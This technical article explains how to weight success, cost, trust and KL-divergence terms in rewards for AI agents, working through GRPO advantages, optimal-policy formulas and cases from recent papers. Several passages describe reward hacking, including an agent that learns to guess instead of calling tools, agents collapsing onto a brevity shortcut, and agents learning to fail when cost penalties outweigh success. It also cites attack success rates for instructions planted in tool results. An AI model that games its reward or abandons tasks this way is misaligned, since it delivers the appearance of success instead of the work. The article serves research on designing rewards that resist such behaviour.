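# Tuning the weights on success, cost, trust and KL divergence in rewards for AI agents

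## What the reward contains and what a weight does

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, that works through a task in many steps. At each step, the model reads the task description, the history so far and the newest observation from its environment, such as an error message or a screenshot. The model writes a response, software extracts an action from the response and executes it, and the environment returns a new observation. *STEP* (2025), a paper on training such agents, defines a trajectory as the whole sequence of states and actions up to the end of the episode. A trajectory is written τ and informally called a "run".

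The policy, π, is the model viewed as a function that takes a history and assigns a probability to every possible next action. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task several times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and the training algorithm adjusts these probabilities to make the better-scoring behaviour more likely. If a program can check the work, for instance by running a test suite, that program is called the verifier. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a model alternates between reasoning in text and running code in a sandbox, and the verifier scores the run once, at the end.

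Success is rarely all that a designer wants. An agent can solve a task at absurd expense, or by breaking its operator's rules, and training can push it into odd behaviour that the starting model never showed. So designers subtract penalties from the credit for success:

R(τ) = S − λ_C·C − λ_T·T − β·log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ))

Here S is success, C is cost, T is a penalty for untrustworthy conduct, and the last term penalizes moving away from a reference policy. The weights are λ_C, λ_T and β. Most published rewards contain only two or three of the four terms. The full formula combines these rewards, and no single paper proposed it.

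### The four terms

S is usually 1 if the verifier accepts the run and 0 if it does not, though the scale varies. *RetroAgent* (2026) trains an agent to plan chemical syntheses. It gives 1.0, before deductions, for a complete route to available building blocks and −1.0 for an ordinary failure, with no partial credit for an unfinished route. Success and failure are then 2 points apart, so a penalty of the same size has half the effect relative to success that it would have on a scale from 0 to 1.

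C covers whatever the run consumed, such as tokens, tool calls, time or money. Designers usually rescale it to a fixed range. *RetroAgent* has separate penalties for the number of model calls in the search and the depth of the route. According to the paper, a heavier depth penalty encourages shorter routes, while a heavier call penalty encourages the search to use fewer model calls.

T is the awkward one. "Trust" has no standard definition in this literature, and papers that penalise untrustworthy conduct measure quite different things. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, counts rule violations. Yu starts from a written security policy, of the sort that lets a banking assistant send money only to a recipient the account holder named. Software turns the policy into a checker that allows or denies each tool call, and the reward is success minus λ times the number of calls the checker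 would deny. (Yu never tunes λ, because the training method uses only whether that count is zero.)

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, measure procedural compliance, meaning whether the agent took the required steps in the required order. They write the rules as formulas in temporal logic, for example that a citation must eventually follow every search, and score each run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. An agent can reach the right answer and still score badly if it answers from memory without opening the file it should have read.

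In *PFedMA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the trust term T concerns other agents' conduct. The trained agent is an orchestrator that picks which agents to consult, and the reward penalizes it for the riskiness of their answers. Risk is the sum of signs of manipulation, weak evidence and disagreement with the other agents consulted. Disagreement counts for less because a lone dissenter may be right. A second language model judges manipulation and weak evidence, so T is itself an estimate that can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) uses "trust" differently, to mean alignment with human preferences and care about which private information a model discloses.

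Yu measured the effect of the choice of definition by training one model, Qwen3-8B, on two different trust signals. One version learned from the policy checker's verdicts, and the other learned from a label that recorded whether an attacker who had planted instructions in the tool results got what they wanted. On held-out tasks, training reduced successful attacks from 12.4% of runs to 0.5% and 0.4% in the two versions. But the version trained on attack labels still broke the written policy in 22.0% of runs, compared with 10.3% for the version trained on verdicts and 37.2% before training. The attack-label figures come from a single training seed, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

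*LAD* (2026) explains that the "trust region" of reinforcement-learning theory limits how much the new policy may differ, after each training update, from the policy that generated the latest runs. This limit is meant to keep training stable and would apply just as well to an agent with no rules to break, so it is unrelated to trust as discussed here.

The fourth term compares the trained policy with π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. The log-ratio is positive when the trained policy is more likely than the reference to produce a given run and negative when it is less likely, so on a single run the term can raise the reward instead of lowering it. The average log-ratio over the trained policy's own runs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

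A run also contains text that the agent did not write, and one might expect this to complicate the ratio. It drops out. Write a_t for the action at step t, h_t for the history before it, and p for the environment's own probabilities of returning each observation o_t. The probability of a whole run is then

p(o₁) · π(a₁|h₁) · p(o₂|h₁,a₁) · π(a₂|h₂) · …

Under the reference policy the p factors are exactly the same, because the environment responds to a given action with the same probabilities whichever policy took it. Dividing one product by the other cancels them:

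log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) = Σ_t log(π(a_t|h_t)/π_ref(a_t|h_t))

The training code sums only over the tokens that the model wrote, so it doesn't need the probability that a website would return a particular page. *RetroAgent* likewise masks tool observations and trains only on the agent's tokens.

### A weight is an exchange rate

λ_C is a price. At λ_C = 0.3, an approach that uses one more unit of cost has to raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points to pay for itself. The number means nothing until one knows the unit.

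*AgensFlow* (Koenigstein, 2026) describes a system that learns which models and steps to use on a task. Its reward is a quality score between 0 and 1, minus 0.3 times token cost, minus 0.15 times a penalty for retries and failures. The quality score comes from a language-model judge, so it is not verified success. Token cost is the token count divided by a cap of 8,000, so a thousand tokens lower the reward by 0.0375. With a cap of 80,000, the same weight of 0.3 would penalize each token a tenth as much, and comparing only the weights would not reveal the difference.

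Some rewards have no visible weights. In PFedMA, the reward for each round is the gain in answer quality, minus the average risk, minus the share of that round's invitation budget that the orchestrator used. Every weight is 1, so the trade-off between the terms depends on how each is normalised. If at most ten agents can join a round, the budget term subtracts 0.1 for each invitation.

Elkoussy and Perez do publish their weights, which are 0.5 on compliance, 0.25 on a correct answer and 0.25 on resemblance to a model solution. Dividing by 0.25 gives the formula above with λ_T = 2. Complete non-compliance lowers the reward by about as much as two correct answers would raise it. The compliance score has its own weights, one for each rule, and rules about the order and number of tool calls carry roughly 73% of the total. Elkoussy and Perez chose that balance partly so that one early arithmetic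 error would not lower the score on every later check. They acknowledge that the logic does not determine these numbers.

Leaving a term out of the reward can be a reasonable decision. Cheng and colleagues wanted their model to use its code tool more often, so they gave it harder problems. They chose not to add a bonus for tool use because the weight would be hard to tune and the model might learn to earn the bonus by using the tool when it didn't need to.

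Suppose an agent produces three kinds of run on a task, none of which breaks a rule, so T = 0. The cost C is 0.8 for a long, correct run, 0.2 for a short, correct run and 0.1 for a short, wrong run. With λ_C = 0.3, and before any KL penalty, their scores are 0.76, 0.94 and −0.03.

### From scores to updates

Many recent agents learn by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares runs of the same task. The algorithm samples a group of runs, subtracts the group's mean reward from each run's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. This division is called group standardisation, and the result is the run's advantage. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) describes how the update makes runs with rewards above the group mean more likely and runs with rewards below it less likely.

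Suppose a group of four runs from the invented task contains one long correct run, one short correct run and two wrong ones. Their mean score is 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Standardising the scores gives advantages of +0.79 for the long correct run, +1.19 for the short one and −0.99 for each failure. If all four runs had the same score, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the reward. Standardisation also changes the effective size of the weights, because it can magnify a small cost difference in a group where every run succeeded. Standard GRPO adds the KL penalty to the training loss separately, so this rescaling does not affect it.

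### Where the weights lead

GRPO is a way of taking steps. The destination can be worked out exactly, at least for an ideal learner that finds the best possible policy. Let r(τ) = S − λ_C·C − λ_T·T, the part of the reward that depends only on the run. The quantity to maximise is the average reward,

J(π) = Σ_τ π(τ)·r(τ) − β·Σ_τ π(τ)·log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ))

Now consider the policy

π*(τ) = π_ref(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β)/Z

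where Z is the sum of π_ref(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β) over all runs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(τ) = β·log(π*(τ)/π_ref(τ)) + β·log Z. Substituting this into J(π) removes π_ref and leaves

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the result this way. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives it by setting the derivative of J to zero under the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which language-model researchers later largely rediscovered.

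The best policy multiplies each run's probability under the reference by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so they sum to one. A run that the reference never produces still has probability zero, whatever its reward. Runs with equal reward keep the proportions they had under the reference. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses this last property in its analysis.

Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so doubling the credit for success, both λs and β together would change nothing. This is why *Potential emergence in LLM agents* works with the penalty coefficient divided by the reward scale. Readers can't interpret a reported β without knowing the scale of the reward. The policy depends on λ_C/β and λ_T/β, so a designer who halves β to let the agent learn more freely also doubles the effective weights of the cost and trust penalties.

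The derivation assumes that the agent controls which run occurs. With a random environment it does not. If a tool works half the time, the formula for whole runs would shift probability towards the runs in which the tool happened to work, and no policy can arrange that. The correct solution then applies at each step:

π*(a|h) ∝ π_ref(a|h)·exp(Q*(h,a)/β)

Q*(h,a) is the agent's expected final reward, minus later KL penalties, if it takes action a and acts optimally afterwards. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses this version, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows how to compute Q* backwards from the last step for text generation. When the environment is deterministic, the stepwise and whole-run solutions are the same.

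### The three kinds of run, worked through

Suppose the environment in the invented task is deterministic and the reference policy succeeds a quarter of the time, mostly by long runs. At β = 0.5, the product π_ref·exp(r/β) is 0.20·exp(1.52) = 0.914 for long correct runs, 0.05·exp(1.88) = 0.328 for short correct runs and 0.75·exp(−0.06) = 0.706 for failed runs. The total is 1.948, of which the two correct kinds make up 64%. The table gives the share of each kind at β = 0.5 and β = 0.1, with λ_C = 0.3 in both cases.

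| Kind of run | Cost C | Score r | Share under reference | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 0.8 | 0.76 | 20% | 46.9% | 39.8% |
| Short, correct | 0.2 | 0.94 | 5% | 16.8% | 60.2% |
| Short, wrong | 0.1 | −0.03 | 75% | 36.3% | 0.06% |
| **All correct runs** | | | **25%** | **63.7%** | **99.9%** |

The cost weight λ_C has little effect at β = 0.5. The ratio of long to short correct runs is 4 to 1 under the reference policy and 2.8 to 1 after training. At β = 0.1, with the same λ_C, short correct runs outnumber long ones. If λ_C were 0, the ratio would stay at 4 to 1 for any β.

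Average cost rises in both cases, from 0.245 under the reference to about 0.44. The lowest-cost runs in this task are failures, and training replaces them with successes that cost more. A cost penalty keeps the agent's average cost lower than it would be after training without the penalty, but not necessarily lower than it was before training.

In a harder task, no short run ever succeeds. The reference produces a long, correct run 20% of the time and a short, wrong one 80% of the time, at the same costs as before. With λ_C = 0.3 and β = 0.1, success again reaches 99.9%. When λ_C rises to 1.5, the long, correct run scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the short, wrong one scores −0.15, so failing earns the higher reward. With β still at 0.1, success falls to about 13%, below the agent's starting rate of 20%.

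Once λ_C exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43, the penalty for the extra 0.7 units of cost that success requires is larger than the whole credit for success. A smaller β then makes success rarer, because the agent is freer to maximise a reward that is now higher for giving up. At λ_C = 1.5 and β = 0.01, success is about 0.2%. On the first task, where short correct runs are available, λ_C = 1.5 does no visible harm. Success at β = 0.1 is 99.7%, and nearly every run is short. A designer who tuned λ_C only on tasks like the first would therefore get no warning that the chosen value could make the agent give up on tasks like the second.

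### Reward and outcome measure

Judged by the reward alone, training worked in the hard task, because the average reward r rose slightly, from −0.160 to −0.157. But the success rate fell by a third. To call the result a failure, the designer needs an outcome measure, a score separate from the reward that is used to judge the trained agent.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formalized this separation in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, calling the outcome measure "fitness". *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) restates it as a search among all candidate rewards R for the one whose trained agent has the highest expected fitness. Tuning weights is a special case, in which the candidates differ only in λ_C, λ_T and β.

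An experiment in the 2009 paper is close to small-scale weight tuning. A simulated creature lived for 75,000 time steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness went up by one for each step on which the creature was not hungry. Water contributed nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty creature could not eat. Singh and colleagues trained creatures under 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and compared the fitness the creatures accumulated.

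The best reward function penalised thirst, which was not part of the fitness function. Fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow band of penalties beat the best reward without a thirst term. Some of the other rewards gave so much for not being thirsty that the creatures drank enough but ate too little.

So the right weight on a term need not equal how much the designer cares about that term. Thirst was not part of the objective Singh and colleagues set, yet their agents did best when the reward penalized it. Likewise, a company that knows the exact price of a token still doesn't know the right λ_C, which depends on how the agent learns and which tasks it meets. The way to find it is to train agents and score them on the outcome measure.

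That measure can be wrong too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests methods that use language models to write rewards for simulated robots. Of 67 policies trained on a set of humanoid tasks, nine scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, but two of its authors watched recordings and judged all nine unnatural. Two raters is a small sample, but some failures are clear without raters. One robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

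## Fixing the weights by hand and keeping the penalties small

The simplest way to set the weights is to choose them before training and keep them fixed. Anyone who reads the reward can then see what the agent gains or loses for each thing it does, and object to it. A project manager can dispute the penalty that λ_C puts on each token without knowing any reinforcement learning. Because the weights don't change during training, a rising reward curve means that the runs have improved by the same standard.

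Fixing the weights also saves compute, because every new set of weights needs a new training run. In *MENTOR*, Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) trained small models to use tools, and said they didn't search all the combinations because of the compute it would take.

Hand-set weights can still be badly wrong. With λ_C = 1.5, the agent in the harder of the two invented tasks learned to give up. The usual protection is to keep the penalties small compared with the credit for success.

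### The ordering rule

Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0, and the penalties on any run total between 0 and M. A successful run then scores at least 1 − M and a failed run at most 0, so every success outscores every failure if M is below 1. When the cost and trust terms both range from 0 to 1, M is λ_C + λ_T, and the designer only has to check that the two weights add up to less than 1.

The rule requires no knowledge of the tasks. The limit of 1.43 in the harder invented task depended on the costs of success and failure there, but a total below 1 is safe both on that task and on any task the designer has never seen.

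But the rule ranks finished runs, and an agent has to choose between strategies without knowing how they will turn out. Suppose λ_C is 0.5. One strategy succeeds 90% of the time at the maximum cost, for an average score of 0.40. Another succeeds half the time at no cost and averages 0.50. The agent scores higher on average with the second, even though the weight obeys the rule.

What a small M does is limit the loss. Ignore the KL term, and let p and c be the success rate and average penalty of the policy that maximises the reward. Let p′ and c′ be the same quantities for any rival. The best policy scores at least as well as the rival, so p − c ≥ p′ − c′, which rearranges to

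p′ − p ≤ c′ − c ≤ M

If the penalties total at most 0.1, they can cost the agent at most 10 percentage points of success. If they total 0.9, the ordering rule still holds, but the loss could be as large as 90 points. (Both results describe an ideal learner, without the rescaling that GRPO applies.)

The reward in *RetroAgent*, the chemistry planner, leaves a wide gap between success and failure. The agent can call the model that proposes reactions 20 times without penalty, and each further call lowers the reward by 0.02, up to a maximum of 0.3. The penalty for route depth has the same threshold, rate and cap. A complete route scores 1.0 before penalties and at least 0.4 after them, while a failed search scores −1.0, or −1.5 if the agent never made a valid tool call.

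A complete route also loses 0.05 for each turn with a tool error or without a valid tool call, and this deduction has no stated cap. If the route already has both maximum penalties, 28 such turns would close the gap of 1.4, and one more would put a success below an ordinary failure. Few searches are likely to have that many, because the environment stops the agent after several turns without progress. Still, the rule is guaranteed only if M includes every deduction.

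Caps also have a drawback, which is that they remove the incentive to limit calls once the cap is reached. The penalty on calls reaches its cap of 0.3 at the 35th call, and further calls add nothing to it. Two searches that each use more than 35 calls get the same penalty, even if one uses far fewer calls than the other.

The ordering rule also suits cost penalties better than trust penalties, because it places every success above every failure, even a success in which the agent broke all its rules. A run in which Yu's banking assistant pays the right bill and then sends money to a stranger would outscore a run in which it pays nobody. A designer who finds this unacceptable has to make the penalty for a violation larger than the reward for success, and accept that the agent may learn to fail in order to stay within the rules. Elkoussy and Perez did this by setting the penalty for complete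 non-compliance to about twice the reward for a correct answer.

### Choosing the units

A small weight keeps a penalty small only if the penalty is measured in a sensible unit. In AgensFlow, Koenigstein sets the unit directly, with the cap of 8,000 tokens. If both penalties stay between 0 and 1, their weights of 0.3 and 0.15 let them remove at most 0.45 from the reward. By the inequality above, the best policy for this reward could fall short of the highest achievable quality score by up to 0.45.

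AgensFlow also penalizes failures outside the reward. To choose its next step, it scores each option by taking its average reward so far, adding a bonus if it has rarely been tried, and subtracting 0.5 times its recorded failure rate. A failure can therefore count twice, once in the reward and again when the system next chooses, so the reward weights alone understate how strongly the system avoids unreliable options.

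Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-RSI*, used earlier runs to set the scale of their reward instead. They trained an agent that works through a computer's command line, with a verifier that runs many separate checks on the result. Some families of tasks have far more checks than others, so a plain count of passed checks would let those families dominate training. They therefore divided the number of passed checks by the 90th percentile of the number of checks in each family's calibration runs. The resulting reward gave partial credit on a comparable scale across families, but no extra credit for finishing the task.

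They then audited 4,352 runs. Failed runs had received 50.09% of all the reward. The average reward was 1.01 for a success and 0.41 for a failure, which implies that about 71% of the runs failed. Any reward with partial credit would give such a large group much of the total. The more serious finding is that 158 failed runs, roughly one in twenty of the failures, scored 1 or more, about as much as a typical success. Forty-eight failures had passed every scenario check that ran but missed the final requirement.

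The revised reward is

R = S + n/(n + D)

where n is the number of checks passed and D is a constant for the task family. The fraction is always below 1, so every failure scores below 1 and every success scores at least 1. This is the ordering rule again, applied to a bonus instead of a penalty. Yang and colleagues doubled D in families where failures had scored highly, which lowers the partial credit, and divided it by four in long tasks where runs had earned little. (A cost penalty of the same shape would avoid the flat stretch in *RetroAgent*, since it stays below a fixed maximum but never stops rising.)

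When Yang and colleagues rescored the same runs with the revised reward, the average reward was 1.50 for successes and 0.24 for failures. The failures' share of the reward dropped to 28.72%, and no failure reached 1. Rescoring old runs can't show whether the agent learns better, but some evidence from training suggests it does. At the same step, a branch trained on the revised reward beat a branch trained on the old one on three of four Terminal-Bench test suites and trailed by 0.19 points on the fourth. Yang and colleagues list a properly matched comparison of the two rewards as future work.

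### Adjusting weights by watching the training

"Fixed" weights have usually been set after some trial and error. Choi and colleagues describe their procedure unusually clearly. Their reward has three parts: whether the answer is correct, whether the model used the same set of tools as a larger teacher model, and whether every tool call ran without an error. They tracked each part during training and changed a weight when one part overwhelmed the others or when training became unstable, with tool use fluctuating or invalid calls suddenly increasing. They wanted to keep all three parts active, not to maximise any single measure.

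This led to weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. To test the choice, Choi and colleagues retrained the model with one weight changed at a time, then once with equal weights. The training used only mathematics problems, not retrieval or general tool calling.

| Weights (answer, same tools, valid calls) | Mathematics | General tool calling | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.7, 0.3, 0.1 (chosen)** | **27.95** | **31.52** | **21.08** |
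| 1.0, 0.3, 0.1 | 27.69 | 30.94 | 19.92 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 26.84 | 30.75 | 20.22 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 27.32 | 30.51 | 20.04 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 | 27.31 | 31.02 | 20.54 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 26.97 | 30.18 | 18.62 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 27.51 | 31.08 | 20.86 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 27.06 | 30.74 | 20.41 |

The chosen weights rank first in every column, but the margins are small and each row is a single training run. The paper's main results give 28.63 on mathematics for the same weights, averaged over ten evaluations rather than the sweep's three. This differs from the sweep's figure by 0.68, which is larger than four of the seven gaps in the mathematics column. The sweep is better evidence that performance varies fairly little near the chosen weights than that 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 are the best ones.

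Removing the bonus for valid calls had the largest effect, lowering the retrieval score by 2.46 points. A weight of 0.1 was enough to prevent this drop, and tripling the weight brought no further gain. Including a term in the reward may therefore matter much more than the exact size of its weight.

Equal weights are the only setting in the table that breaks the ordering rule, because a wrong answer with both bonuses would earn 0.66 while a correct answer with neither would earn 0.33. Yet this setting did slightly better on mathematics than weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which obey the rule, probably because the three parts of the reward seldom conflict here. In a small model that Choi and colleagues examined before training, a single invalid tool call was associated with a fall in accuracy from 73.2% to 43.4%, so rewarding valid calls mostly rewards runs that were already more likely to be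 right.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, varied the strength of a penalty on tool calls. Their penalty is a discount rather than a subtraction. The model attempts each question 16 times, at least twice without tools, and the training code multiplies each run's reward by

d + (1 − d)·exp(−k·(c − c_min))

Here d is the share of the 16 attempts that were wrong, c is the number of tool calls in the run, c_min is the smallest number in any correct run, and k is the strength of the penalty, normally 1. Consider a correct run with two more calls than it needed. If 12 of the 16 attempts were correct, the run keeps 35% of its reward. If only two were correct, it keeps 89%. The penalty is therefore heavy on questions the model finds easy and almost disappears on hard ones. (The multiplication has an odd side effect. A badly formatted run scores −1, so under the published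 formula extra tool calls make that penalty smaller.)

The discount never reaches zero, so on mathematics problems, where a well-formatted wrong answer scores 0, a correct answer outscores a wrong one at any value of k. Accuracy fell when k was too large, even though the reward obeyed this ordering rule. Chen and colleagues suggest that a heavy penalty restricts exploration, because a model that learns early to avoid tools has little chance to discover where they help.

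Moderate values of k did better than no penalty at all, and Chen and colleagues report that accuracy was not very sensitive to the exact value. They also trained a version without the discount. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, this version made 3.49 tool calls per question instead of 1.99, and its answer score was 51.2 instead of 54.1. The penalty on cost had therefore also improved success, as the penalty on thirst did for Singh and colleagues' creatures.

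### A reward that paid for the wrong behaviour

*WeaveAgent* (Pang, 2026) used simple arithmetic to find a mistake in a hand-set reward. The agent is a small vision-language model that answers questions about very large aerial and satellite images. It can answer some questions by looking at the image, but others require a tool, such as one that outlines objects at full resolution. The first reward gave 1.0 for a correct answer, 0.3 for choosing the right tool and 0.1 for correct formatting. On questions that needed a tool, a model that made no tool call still received a fifth of the tool credit.

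A correct tool call on its own earned 0.35, made up of 0.3 for the tool and 0.05 for half the formatting credit. It could not earn the 1.0 for a correct answer because the run contained no answer. A model that skipped the tool and guessed correctly earned 1.0 for the answer, 0.06 as consolation and 0.05 for formatting, for a total of 1.11.

| What the model does on a question that needs a tool | First reward | Repaired reward |
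|---|---|---|
| Calls the right tool | 0.35 | 2.25 |
| Calls the wrong tool | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Neither calls a tool nor answers | 0.06 | 0 |
| Answers directly, correctly | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Answers directly, wrongly | 0.11 | 0.25 |

If direct answers are right with probability p, they earn an average reward of 0.11 + p, which exceeds 0.35 once p passes 0.24. Pang measured p at 0.285, so answering directly earned more reward. During training, the average reply shrank to between 16 and 25 tokens, well below the 70 to 80 or so that a tool call took.

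The threshold of 0.24 holds only if the model always picks the right tool. If it does so 80% of the time, the average reward for a call is 0.29, and guessing has a higher expected reward once p exceeds 0.18.

This reward follows the ordering rule because its secondary terms add up to at most 0.4, far less than the 1.0 for a correct answer. The fault was in the definition of success, which counted a correct tool call, the behavior Pang wanted, as a failure to answer.

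The repaired reward raises the tool weight to 1.0 and the formatting weight to 0.5, and removes the consolation. It also gives a correct call full credit for the answer, on the grounds that the tool will supply it. That last change would have been enough alone, because with the old weights a correct call would have scored 1.35 against at most 1.11 for a direct answer. Pang describes the new ordering as independent of how accurate the model's guesses are. This is true when the model calls the right tool. If the model sometimes picks the wrong one, the ordering is guaranteed only if it picks correctly more than half the time.

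Evidence that the repair improved the agent is weak. With one training seed, overall accuracy went from 24.3% to 25.0%, which is within the noise. The agent chose the right tool on 323 of the 400 tool questions both before and after training on the new reward. It had learned this skill earlier, by imitating examples of correct calls. Before that, it never made a call in the required format, so raising the weight on correct calls would have had no effect. In 85–90% of groups, every attempt earned the same reward, which gave GRPO nothing to learn from in those groups.

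Even so, the case is a good argument for rewards that people can read. A table of five outcomes revealed the fault, and making such a table doesn't require a training run.

### Trade-offs that no weight selects

A weighted sum has another limitation, well known in multi-objective optimisation. Suppose a designer can choose among three agents. The first succeeds 40% of the time at an average cost of 0.1, the second 60% at 0.5, and the third 90% at 0.9. None is worse than another on both success and cost, so each is a reasonable choice for someone. Economists and engineers call such a set a Pareto front.

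No value of λ_C makes the middle agent the best. It beats the cheap agent only if 0.60 − 0.5λ_C exceeds 0.40 − 0.1λ_C, which requires λ_C below 0.5, and it beats the expensive agent only if λ_C is above 0.75. On a graph of success against cost, the middle agent lies below the straight line that joins the other two, and maximizing a weighted sum never selects a point below such a line. A front that contains points like this is called non-convex.

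The standard reply is to let the agent randomise. An agent that tosses a coin at the start of each task, then behaves like either the low-cost agent or the high-cost one, succeeds 65% of the time at an average cost of 0.5, which beats the middle agent. A language model already samples its actions and can read its own history, so in principle it can pick a strategy at the first step and stick to it. Mixing strategies this way fills in every dent in the front, so each point on the new front is the best, or tied for best, for some set of weights.

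At λ_C = 0.625, the cheap agent, the expensive agent and every mixture of the two have the same score. Slightly below that value the expensive agent scores highest, and slightly above it the cheap one does. A designer who wants an average cost of 0.5 can therefore keep adjusting λ_C and see success jump between 40% and 90% without reaching that target. A KL penalty makes the optimal policy change smoothly with λ_C, but the designer still has to find the weight that gives a particular average cost by trial and error.

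The reply also holds only if averages are all that matter. That may be true for a company with a monthly token budget. But a customer who needs every run to cost less than 0.6 can't use a coin toss that leads to 0.9 half the time, and might well prefer a middle agent whose runs all cost about 0.5, even though it succeeds less often.

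## Paying for low cost only when the task is solved

Keeping penalties small protects success only if their size affects training. Under GRPO, their size has no effect when every run in a group has failed, because group standardisation cancels the weight. This is the main argument for a gated reward, which counts cost and other secondary terms only if the agent solved the task.

### How a small weight vanishes

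Suppose an agent attempts a hard problem eight times and fails every time, and two of the eight runs are short. The reward is 1 for success plus a bonus of w for a short run. Six runs score 0 and two score w, so the group's mean is w/4 and its standard deviation is 0.433w. The advantage of each short run is

(w − w/4) / 0.433w = 1.73

The weight w cancels, so the short failures get an advantage of +1.73 and the long failures get −0.58 whether the designer set w to 0.1 or 0.5. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. If K of n failed runs earn the bonus, each of those K runs has an advantage of √((n − K)/K). A single short run among eight failures gets 2.65, so the update from each short run is strongest when short runs are rare.

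A graded cost penalty has the same problem. If every run in a group fails and none breaks a rule, each run scores −λ_C·C. λ_C cancels when the scores are normalized, so each run's advantage is the group's mean cost minus its own cost, divided by the standard deviation of the costs. Since two runs seldom use exactly the same number of tokens, nearly every group of failures trains the agent to fail using fewer tokens.

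The weight w affects the advantages again if even one run in the group succeeds. Suppose one of the six long runs had been correct. With w at 0.1, the correct run would have an advantage of +2.62 and the short failures −0.15, but raising w to 0.5 would give the short failures +0.71.

Groups without a success are common on hard problems. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the untrained Qwen3-4B model solved 7.6% of held-out mathematics problems in four attempts. At least 85% of groups of eight attempts would therefore contain no correct answer (0.924 squared, and more if some problems are much harder than others).

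### A model with two rewards

Li and colleagues analyse the problem with a primary reward R_P, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward R_A, such as brevity. Each is 0 or 1. On a given prompt the model chooses among three actions:

- The null action earns neither reward.
- The shortcut always earns R_A, and also earns R_P with probability η.
- The full attempt earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns R_P alone with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

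The symbol η denotes the compatibility of the two rewards, and at η = 0 no response can earn both. The primary success rate, ρ, is low on hard tasks.

If the reward is the plain sum R_P + R_A, the shortcut earns 1 + η on average and the full attempt earns 2η + (1 − η)ρ. The shortcut earns (1 − η)(1 − ρ) more, which is positive unless η or ρ equals 1. Taking the shortcut guarantees brevity, but even a full attempt may be incorrect.

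Theorem 1 extends this to GRPO. It covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike, gives more for earning one than for earning neither, and gives at least as much for earning both as for earning one. If η and ρ are below 1, the probability of the shortcut tends to 1 from any starting policy. The proof uses the average update rather than the updates from randomly sampled groups.

In one computed example, η is 0.1, ρ is 0.9, and the starting policy makes a full attempt 45% of the time and takes the shortcut 5% of the time. Full attempts become more common at first, but after 10,235 updates the policy takes the shortcut 99% of the time. If the designer's real goal is 90% correctness and 10% brevity, the outcome measure ends near 0.19, whereas a policy of full attempts would have scored 0.83.

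For the plain sum, this is unsurprising because the designer has set the wrong weights, which give the shortcut the higher average reward. Li and colleagues support the claim that small weights are also unsafe with computations, not a theorem. For η = 0, they calculated how large the auxiliary weight can be, as a fraction of the primary weight, before GRPO ends at the shortcut.

| Success rate ρ of a full attempt | Limit implied by average reward | GRPO, starting with 85% full attempts | GRPO, starting with 60% shortcuts |
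|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

The 0 in the last row means that the shortcut won at every ratio tested, down to 0.001. At a success rate of 0.2 or less, the same was true even from the better starting policy. But on easy prompts, GRPO tolerates larger weights than the average reward suggests.

Because a training set contains both easy and hard prompts, Li and colleagues conclude that no single weight is safe for all of them. But the model treats each prompt separately, and an agent loses little by taking the shortcut on a prompt it would rarely solve. The serious damage comes if learning the shortcut on those prompts leads the agent to take it on prompts it could have solved. That is plausible because a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, but the model does not include this effect.

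### The gated reward

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). ("Trust" here refers to a reward that the designer relies on, and has nothing to do with the agent's conduct.) With one auxiliary reward, the formula is

R = R_P · (1 + λR_A)/(1 + λ)

At λ = 1, a correct short answer scores 1, a correct long answer scores 0.5, and every wrong answer scores 0. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, their scores are equal and their advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from that group about being short.

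Theorem 2 gives the reverse of Theorem 1. With the gated reward, the probability of the full attempt tends to 1 from any starting policy and for any positive λ, if ρ > 0 and η < 1. A response that earns only the auxiliary reward has the lowest score in its group, so its advantage is never positive.

The gate also works with a graded cost. Replacing R_A with 1 − C, where C runs from 0 to 1, turns the formula into

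R = S · (1 − κC), with κ = λ/(1 + λ)

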